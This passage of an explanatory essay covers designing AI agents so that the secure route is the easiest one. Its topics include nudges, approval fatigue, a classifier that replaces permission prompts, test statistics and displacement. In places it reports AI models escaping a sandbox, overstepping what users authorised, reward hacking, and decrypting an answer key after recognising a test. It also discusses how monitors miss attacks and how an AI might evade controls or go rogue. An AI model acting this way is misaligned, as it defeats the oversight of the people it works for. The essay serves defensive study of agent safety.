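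In this game, accepting the default was a good strategy. Without a default, GPT-4o Mini earned 143 points on average, less than the 150 it would have earned by choosing at random. With one, it earned about 180, more than people's 175 and close to the 184 that ideal play would have earned. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reported that people accepted good and bad defaults equally often, so they were not judging each default on its merits either.

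The second nudge did more harm. The program recommended a random basket, either at the start or after the player made a provisional choice, and opened one of its fuller cells for free. People took 25% of the late recommendations, while many models took between 42% and 77%. People's earnings hardly changed, but most models earned less than people did. GPT-4o earned 171 points without recommendations, the same as people, but at most 159 when the recommendations came at the start.

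The third nudge lowered the charge for opening cells in one random row from 3 points to 1. If that row held the most valuable prize, 94% of people opened a cell there first. If it did not, only 57% did, compared with 83% for GPT-4o and 100% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models gave more weight than people did to the lower charge and less to how useful the information was, although starting in that row was sometimes reasonable because even information about a minor prize can be worth a point.

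The fourth nudge gave the player information instead of pointing to an answer. The program opened six cells at the start, choosing three with a mathematical model of how people search. People earned 175 points, compared with 163 when all six cells were random. GPT-5's score rose from 172 to 180, but GPT-4o Mini's stayed between 130 and 138 whichever cells were open. An agent benefits from this nudge only if it uses the information, while a good default can help even a weak agent.

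Sensitivity to nudges also depends on how much reasoning an agent does before it acts. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 chose the default 99% of the time, but with medium reasoning it did so less often than people did. In those games, the low reasoning setting cost nearly 30 times as much as the minimal one, and the medium setting more than 100 times as much. A company that reduces reasoning to save money may therefore make its agent easier to steer. Asking models to think step by step, or showing them examples of human play, did not solve the problem.

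All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the game is much simpler than most work. However, *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) finds that ordinary nudges also influence agents that operate graphical interfaces.

### Nudges in an online shop

In the shopping experiments, Cherep and colleagues gave agents two product pages from a simulated shop and asked them to put the better product in the cart. Software between the agent and the shop added a line below one product's name, such as a claim that it was a best seller or the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site. The researchers tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials, and 30 people chose between the same products. This table shows how much the added line changed a product's chance of being chosen, in percentage points:

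| Chooser | Products with their original prices and ratings | Products with equal prices and ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9.9 | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.5 | 0.0 |

With the original prices and ratings, only eight of the 17 models responded to the added line more strongly than people did. Several of the others relied on a different cue. A higher rating made o4 Mini 81 points more likely to choose a product, compared with 5 points for people, and GPT-4.1 Nano nearly always chose the first product it saw. When ratings and prices were equal, little else distinguished the products, and the added line influenced most of the agents much more.

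An agent choosing between two tools that can both finish its task may be in a similar position. If so, a default could be most useful when agents take more authority than they need. This is a guess, because the experiments involved products, not tools.

Instructions about the user's preferences could cancel the nudge or strengthen it. When the prompt said the user did not trust expert recommendations, the added line barely affected the six models in this part of the study. When the prompt said the user valued them highly, the agents nearly always followed the line and mostly ignored price and rating. A company can therefore protect an agent from a cue that the company anticipates, but a short instruction may also make the agent disregard everything else.

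### Who sets the default

These results suggest that designers can strongly influence which option an agent chooses. If a tool's description marks the narrow option as the usual one, many agents will probably use it. But anyone who can write text that the agent reads can influence it in the same way. A shop can call its own product a best seller, and a stranger can write in a project's instructions that it is usually run with administrator rights.

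Some sellers may already be adapting to agents. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh studied more than six million product listings on the online marketplace Etsy and found that the text became more informative to AI agents after ChatGPT's release. This does not show that sellers meant to influence agents.

Security filters are a poor defence against nudges. Cherep points out in an interview (Dolan, 2026, *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*) that software can potentially detect and remove an attack, but nudges will always be present. A nudge such as "This product is a best seller" contains no malicious instruction and may be true.

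Designers can have software apply the default, so that it doesn't depend on how the model responds to text. For example, if the maintenance agent calls a database tool without naming a credential, the tool can use the limited token. The agent then gets narrow access without having to choose it, and nothing it reads can change that default. Text may still persuade the agent to request the administrator token, so the designer also has to decide whether that request can succeed.

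In December 2022, Amazon announced that all new storage "buckets" in S3, its cloud storage service, would block public access by default from April 2023, including those that customers create through scripts. This was already the default for buckets created on Amazon's web page. Customers who want to publish files can still turn the setting off, but a new bucket is now private unless someone changes it. Existing buckets kept their settings, so the new default did not protect data that was already exposed.

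### The supervisor's easiest answer

Companies often rely on a person to stop an agent that makes a bad choice. The agent asks for permission before it runs a command, and the command doesn't run until the person approves it. This follows the rule of fail-safe defaults, but the person wants the work to continue, and clicking "yes" is the easiest way to make that happen. The prompt therefore conflicts with Yee's guideline that the most comfortable answer should grant the least authority, because "yes" grants whatever the agent has asked for.

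Clicking without reading can even be a reasonable use of time. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, one of which would do damage that takes 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) to repair. Reading a request carefully takes 20 seconds and always reveals the harmful one. On average, each careful reading saves

10,000 / 1,000 = 10 seconds,

which is half of what it costs. The person loses less time by approving everything and repairing the damage.

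A designer can change this result by having the agent ask for approval less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing, which lets Claude Code work freely inside fixed limits, reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. If the 840 prompts this would remove from the example are all harmless, one of the remaining 160 is harmful. Reading a prompt then saves an average of 10,000 / 160 = 62.5 seconds, about three times as long as the reading takes.

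Anthropic previously reported that users accepted about 93% of requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97%. Most requests are harmless, so users could in principle accept this many even if they read each one carefully. But they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which suggests that they pay more attention when they can see what the agent intends to do overall.

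To measure directly how much attention people pay to permission prompts, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

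Anthropic used the study to justify changing its own product. The testers also worked in a practice environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within sessions, since the stakes stayed the same throughout. The decline fits *approval fatigue*, the loss of attention in people who have to approve many actions.

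People who tire of prompts can also turn them off. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run some commands without asking. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can run almost any other command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

Experience changes how people supervise agents. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions. Anthropic found that experienced users approve automatically about twice as often but also interrupt the agent more. They seem to watch for signs of trouble instead of judging each step. Watching takes less effort, but the supervisor has to notice the problem in time, because an interruption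 cannot undo a deletion. Watching is also harder when one person runs several agents.

### Careful reviewers who approve without looking

People who carefully review a coding agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. About half (105) said that they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 64 (61%) also said that they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The share among the other respondents was 67%, and the difference could easily be chance.

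Of the seven kinds of action in the survey, respondents were most casual about letting the agent use the internet or connected tools, which 36% often approved without a close look. They were most careful about secrets and other sensitive files, but 21% still often approved those requests without looking closely. A code review might not catch the resulting harm, because an agent can read a password and send it away without leaving a trace in the code.

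Among respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Other differences between the groups could explain the gap, so warnings do not necessarily make people careless, but the result gives little reason to expect that another warning would solve the problem.

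Respondents who inspected diffs, which show which lines of a file have changed, were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without careful checking, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

The survey relied on people's own accounts of their habits, and approving a familiar, harmless action without close review can be sensible. It also did not cover rules that approve some actions in advance. However, its results are consistent with those of Anthropic's experiment, which recorded what people did.

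The amount of freedom respondents gave their agents also varied more by person than by activity. Differences between respondents accounted for about 28% of the variation, and differences between activities, such as testing and planning, accounted for about 2%. If a company leaves these settings to individuals, the permissions on a sensitive project may therefore depend mainly on who runs the agent. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on the settings.

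### Letting a program approve

If people approve nearly everything, a program may be able to do the job better. Claude Code's "auto mode" replaces most prompts with a *classifier*, a language model that judges whether each action should go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three levels of checking:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead.
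2. So do changes to files inside the project, because the user can review and reverse them later.
3. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore cannot influence the classifier's decision, and text that a stranger planted in a file or web page does not reach the classifier directly. But withholding this content also removes useful information. If the agent tries to cancel job 123, the classifier may be unable to tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

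A quick first check blocks anything doubtful, and a second, slower check reconsiders what the first one blocked. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first check alone would have blocked 8.5%, and the two together blocked 0.4%. The second check also lets through some dangerous actions that the first caught. On a set of real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised, adding the second check raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

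The two checks together catch about 83% of overeager actions. This figure comes from only 52 actions, of which about nine got through, so the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is wide, from about 9% to 30%. If an agent attempted ten such actions and the misses were independent, the chance that at least one would get through is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%, so a company still has to limit what the agent can reach.

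In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but overestimated what the user had agreed to. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier might treat that request as consent to overwrite the project's shared history. Adding more examples of dangerous commands would not fix this mistake, because the difficulty is in deciding how much a vague request covers.

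Anthropic concludes that auto mode is a large improvement for someone who would otherwise turn off all checks, but arguably a step back for someone who reads every request carefully. The later experiment suggests that few people do. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, while the testers blocked 13.6%. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers stopped 6 that it had allowed.

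Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and looked for serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. It found such harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Attackers can look for the classifier's weak points. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of the results to improve the classifier, it missed 7% of all of Apollo's attacks, down from 12%. Among the attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed.

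In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, except where a user or administrator had already set a default. If users change nothing, a program now checks the agent's riskier actions, which they previously had to check themselves. The new default may be less secure for someone who read every approval prompt.

When the classifier blocks an action, it also sends the agent an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or ends the run if no user is present. After a mistaken block, the agent usually needs only one more attempt, so the classifier can be fairly strict.

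### When to ask a person

The earlier calculation assumed that a person who reads a request always recognises danger. To drop that assumption, let *q* be the chance that the action is harmful, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, *d* the chance that the person would stop it, and *a* the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile when

*q* × *d* × *L* > *a*.

In the example with 160 requests, *q* is 1/160, *L* is 10,000 seconds and *a* is 20 seconds. If *d* is 1, asking saves 62.5 seconds on average. If the person understands only a quarter of the dangerous commands, asking saves 15.6 seconds, which is less than the 20 seconds it takes. At the 5% that Anthropic's testers reached late in their sessions, it saves about 3 seconds.

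A designer should therefore reserve approval prompts for actions that are rare, hard to reverse and possible for the user to judge. Frequent prompts make users less attentive, which reduces *d*. If the user can undo an action in five minutes, *L* falls to 300 seconds and even perfect attention saves less than 2 seconds per request. For such actions, a backup or an undo button is more useful than an approval prompt.

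If the person cannot judge the action, the designer should set a fixed limit instead, as Anthropic did for office workers who could not be expected to read commands. Auto mode has similar limits on actions such as sending secrets outside the company. The classifier should never approve these, even if the user asks, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

People's preferences fit these conditions fairly well. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to ask when instructions were ambiguous. Users are particularly well placed to answer the second kind of question because they know what they meant by a vague request, which the classifier often cannot infer. A question such as "Do you want me to delete the branches on the shared server too?" is also easier to answer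 than a request to approve a long command.

Wu and colleagues recommend showing which files or systems an action will affect and what will change, in a form as easy to check as a diff. They leave it to future studies to test whether such previews improve decisions or only make people more confident.

Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for important changes to systems that customers depend on. Fewer prompts should make reviewing easier, but they also give people less practice at it. Wu and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who warned in 1983 that the less often an automated system fails, the less practised its operators become at catching the remaining failures.

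## Testing whether the secure route really is the easiest

The choice model predicts that the maintenance agent will use a limited token once the company issues one automatically, but that prediction depends on guesses about effort and success. To check it, the company can run the same jobs under both the old and new ways of issuing tokens, keeping the agent's model and prompt and the machine's starting state the same. An agent may behave differently between runs, so each job needs several runs.

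If the company plans several changes, it should test each one separately and then all of them together, because they can interact. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated more when either of Gomez's two measures was used alone than when neither was used.

### What to record

For each version of the design, the company should record:

1. how often the agent keeps to the secure route for the whole run;
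2. how often it completes the job;
3. how often it stops or asks for help on a job it could have done;
4. which routes it uses that are not on the designer's list.

The third measure requires jobs that the company knows the agent can do. Otherwise, a needless stop looks the same as a sensible one.

An experiment by the developers of the Qwen models shows why the company needs to record the route as well as the result. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team trained a coding model with and without a monitor. The monitor read the full record of each attempt and reduced the reward if it found a shortcut, such as looking up the published fix. These are the average results on three sets of software repairs:

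| Result | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests with no detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Used a detected shortcut, whether or not it passed | 37.8% | 1.3% |

With the monitor, the model solved far more tasks without a detected shortcut, although its total pass rate fell by nearly 8 percentage points. A designer who recorded only the total pass rate would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse.

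The monitor also took the measurements, so it counted any shortcut it missed as honest work. To reduce this problem, the Qwen Team had a separate reviewing agent read a sample of attempts after each stage of training. When the reviewer found a new, recurring shortcut, the team added it to the monitor's list.

Someone has to read complete runs to find new routes. *BenchShield* (2026) found reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way the designer did not intend, in 314 of 456 runs (69%). The agents did legitimate work before they took a shortcut, so neither a scan of the environment at the start nor a check of the final answer would have caught the shortcut. Labellers also found a recurring shortcut missing from their prepared list.

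### What zero failures allow

Suppose the maintenance agent completes 300 test runs with the new tokens and never touches the administrator token. Its true rate of misuse may still be above zero. To find an upper bound, the company can ask which rate *u* would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − *u*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

The company can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) applies this formula to small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. It warns against concluding from such a trial that the treatment is harmless.

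At a rate of 1%, the agent would misuse the administrator token about 100 times in 10,000 deployed runs. The true rate could be far lower, but 300 runs cannot show that. The table gives the number of clean runs needed to rule out various rates with 95% confidence:

| Rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Expected misuses in 10,000 runs at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 500 |
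| 1% | 299 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 50 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1 |

Testing takes fewer runs if less confidence is acceptable. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the same method to agents trained by reinforcement learning, calculates that about 45 runs without a failure can rule out a 5% failure rate with 90% confidence.

In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) use the formula to decide when an agent's record is good enough for it to act without approval. They criticise the common rule of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals, since ten clean runs cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%.

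Testing is a poor way to show that something will almost never happen. If the agent misuses the administrator token in only 0.01% of runs, the chance of at least one misuse in 10,000 runs is still 63%. For a 95% chance of no misuse in those runs, the rate would have to be about 1 in 195,000, and the company would need around 584,000 test runs without a misuse to show that. If one misuse would be a disaster, removing the token makes more sense.

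### When the bound fails

The formula assumes the runs are independent. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 jobs repeated ten times each. If the agent handles a given job the same way every time, the company has only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 10%.

Published safety results often leave this unclear. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined selected results from several developers. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each, and a Gemini report gave 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the task. None of these numbers can simply replace *n* in the formula. If a developer reports a 0% rate without the number of trials or the rounding rule, readers cannot tell whether any failures occurred.

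The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. Suppose one deployed job in ten runs while the service that issues limited tokens is down, which the test never included. If the agent uses the administrator token in half of those jobs, its overall rate of misuse is at least 5%, or 500 in 10,000 runs. Removing a safeguard, such as the mask an agent trained with, also changes the conditions. Taneja and Weber point out that an agent's record under human approval may reflect how well the reviewer caught its mistakes, so it is weak evidence of what the agent will do without one.

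Testing is harder when the agent can tell a test from real work. Anthropic reports that a Claude model once identified the benchmark it was being tested on and used that knowledge to decrypt the answer key. Suppose an agent never misuses the token when it suspects a test, but misuses it in 2% of deployed runs. Its record will be perfect after 300 tests or 300,000, but it will then misuse the token about 200 times in 10,000 deployed runs.

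Combining different kinds of test may not help. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it infers it is being tested, that strategy limits how much all the tests together can reveal. A company can make its tests harder to recognise by basing them on real jobs and running them on machines set up like those in use. It should also keep recording the same four measures after deployment.

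### When closing one route makes another popular

If a designer closes an easy route, the agent takes whichever remaining option scores highest. This is called *displacement*, and it is well documented among criminals who send malicious email.

For years, many attackers relied on macros, small programs stored inside Word and Excel documents. They had to persuade the recipient to open the document and click a button that let the macro run. In February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office would block the most common kind, VBA macros, by default in files from the internet. It had announced a similar change in October 2021 for an older kind of Excel macro.

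The security company Proofpoint tracked the effect in *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, which reports that the use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Computer Weekly gives Proofpoint's counts for VBA macros, which fell from just under 70 campaigns a month to just over 21. In the same period, campaigns that used Windows shortcuts or container files (files that hold other files) rose by nearly 175%. Shortcut use rose by 1,675%, though a rise that large implies attackers had seldom used them before.

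Containers were attractive because they got around the block. Office recognised a downloaded file by a label that Windows attached to it. Windows labelled a downloaded container but not the document inside, so Office treated that document as if it had not come from the internet.

The figures are an imperfect measure of the block's effect. They end in June 2022, before Microsoft had finished introducing the block, so some attackers probably changed their methods in anticipation. They cover only campaigns that Proofpoint's researchers analysed, and a single large criminal group could noticeably change a month's total.

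These percentages also don't show whether attacks fell overall. Suppose 70 campaigns used macros at first and 20 used containers or shortcuts. A 66% fall in the first group and a 175% rise in the second would leave about 24 and 55, so the total would drop from 90 to 79. If 40 campaigns had used containers or shortcuts at first, the same percentages would raise the total from 110 to 134. A company testing its own design should therefore count insecure actions by every route, including routes it has not closed.

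Attackers kept switching to different file types. CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft's decision to block macros* reports that macros had almost disappeared from Proofpoint's data by early 2023. Disk images, a kind of container, became less popular after a Microsoft update in November 2022 removed part of their advantage. Attackers also tried web page attachments, PDFs and files for the note-taking program OneNote. IBM saw large OneNote campaigns in the first three months of 2023 and very few afterwards, probably because Microsoft began blocking dangerous files embedded in OneNote documents that April.

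Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* concludes that no single reliable technique replaced macros. One group that had depended almost entirely on macros tried up to six methods in a month. Experimenting took time and skill, so the block did make the attackers' work harder. Some later methods avoid file rules altogether. Microsoft (2025) describes attackers who trick people into pasting malicious code into their own computers, and Microsoft (2026) lists this among the methods still in heavy use.

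### Displacement in AI agents

The Qwen Team saw a similar pattern in its coding model. It had removed later fixes from the projects' histories and cut off network access for tasks that did not need it. Attempts that searched the history then passed 56.6% of the time, slightly below the 60.0% average. But the 4.3% of attempts that retrieved a solution from elsewhere passed 72.3% of the time. In ImpossibleBench, making the tests read-only also left other ways of cheating open.

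A narrow fix may not stop the underlying trick. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes simulations in which a model looked for loopholes in a set of rules and the researchers' program repeatedly patched them. In five settings, the model was still finding new loopholes after 100 rounds, although its best scores usually came early. Many patches changed a rule's wording without removing what made the loophole profitable, so the model could follow the new wording and still use the same trick.

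The right fix depends on why the shortcut worked. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recommends changing the reward if it encourages behaviour the designer does not want, and changing the environment if a bug or a missing constraint lets the agent bypass the task. The two causes can overlap.

Displacement can also help the designer. Unlike an email attacker, who has no secure way to infect a computer, the maintenance agent can free disk space securely. If the company removes the administrator token, the agent's next-easiest option is to request a limited one, which is what the company wants. The designer should therefore identify the next-easiest route before closing the easiest one.

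### Signs of a design that has failed

Once the agent is in use, the company can watch for a growing list of exceptions, which is one sign that the secure route has become too difficult. People usually add an exception because the permitted route cannot do some part of their work, and each exception may grant more than they intended, as the approved address did in Claude Cowork. The company should look for jobs that keep needing exceptions and build a secure route for them. Any exceptions that remain should have an expiry date.

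If several agents or employees use the same credential, getting a separate one is probably too slow. Sharing also makes it hard to tell who did what, or to cut off one agent without stopping the others. The accounts that programs use deserve particular attention, because Microsoft's 2025 report finds that they often have high privileges and weak controls. The company should issue each agent its own short-lived token automatically, because a rule against sharing would not remove the delay.

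Staff who switch a control off often do so because it interrupts them too much. Taneja and Weber, whose company makes software that checks agents' actions, tested it on an agent following 53 sets of published instructions. The software interrupted the agent an average of 3.2 times per set. Letting routine commands run without approval would have cut that by 85%, to about 0.5. The company should reserve interruptions for serious actions and make the control easier to use. Microsoft did something similar in July 2022, when it paused the macro block after users complained. Malwarebytes reports that Microsoft wanted to make the change easier to use and resumed it later that month.

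An agent that keeps attempting a blocked action may not have found another way to finish its job. In Taneja and Weber's test, the software held an installation for review. The agent then tried to install the same program from another source, and the software blocked that attempt as more dangerous. The company should first check that the secure route can do the job, then include instructions for using it in the refusal. If the agent still repeats the action, the system should end the run or hand the job to a person.

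### What isolation hides

These signs are useful only if someone can see them, and isolation can make that harder. Claude Cowork's virtual machine, for example, blocks companies' security software, so administrators have to rely on logs they collect afterwards. If a company collects the logs once an hour, a harmful action goes unseen for half an hour on average.

Attackers exploit the same blind spot. Microsoft's 2025 report describes intruders who install their own virtual machines to hide their activity from security tools. A company that is used to virtual machines it cannot inspect may be slower to notice a hostile one.

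Logs can also omit the cause of a problem. If planted text persuades an agent to send data through an approved service, the log records only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect what tools return before the agent reads it, even though this adds some delay and does not catch everything.

When the company compares designs with and without isolation, it should count lost visibility as a disadvantage of isolation. For example, it can have a test agent attempt a harmless forbidden action under each design, then check whether anyone receives an alert and how long the alert takes to arrive. If isolation delays the alert, the company can record activity at the boundary of the virtual machine or send logs out continuously.

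### Routes that nobody foresaw

A more general objection is that the approach weakens as agents improve. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often by getting around restrictions nobody thought to write down. Its models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task and searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test.

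Carlsmith extends the argument to what he calls "superhuman strategies", which are ways of seeking power that people could not have thought of, could not recognise while an AI was using them, or both. People cannot be sure they have closed off a strategy in advance if they could not have thought of it, and watching the AI will not reveal a strategy they cannot recognise.

People may miss even strategies they can recognise, because they rarely have time to check everything. Suppose reviewers check a random 10% of an AI's actions and a harmful plan takes three actions. The chance that they check none of the three is 0.9³, or about 73%. Review can also come too late if the AI carries out the whole plan quickly.

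Carlsmith recommends having a team try to defeat the controls, but the test is informative only if the team is about as capable as the AI and tries as hard as it can. Any AIs on the team might deliberately not report weaknesses. The test environment must also resemble the real one in every way the AI might exploit, and the designers may not know what those ways are. Even a capable and honest team could miss a way around the controls that the AI would find.

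One reply is that many useful AI systems are not capable enough for this argument to fully apply. Carlsmith thinks it may be possible to keep roughly human-level systems within safe limits while they do valuable work, including research on controlling stronger ones. If people can recognise every harmful strategy available to such a system, they do not face the problem of superhuman strategies. However, AI abilities are uneven, so a system that is roughly human-level in most respects might still find a strategy that people would miss.

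Another reply is that a hard limit, such as keeping production credentials off the maintenance agent's machine, can work even if nobody foresees the agent's route. The designer then has to show that the boundary holds, a narrower task than listing every possible plan. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that engineers can check an explicit policy and the software enforcing it against a specification, rather than relying only on tests against known attacks.

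The boundary can have flaws, and a more capable agent is more likely to find them. In Anthropic's products, widely used isolation software held up, while the parts Anthropic built itself had flaws. This is a reason to build the boundary from well-tested components, with as few custom parts as possible.

For an AI far more capable than people, Carlsmith doubts that any of this would be enough without trustworthy help from other systems of superhuman ability. But he notes that restrictions can affect an AI's choice even if they leave some routes open. In the earlier example, cooperating was worth 3 to the AI, and going rogue was worth 5.5 because it had a 10% chance of success. If better limits reduced that chance to 5%, going rogue would be worth

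0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × (−5) = 0.25,

and the AI would prefer to cooperate.
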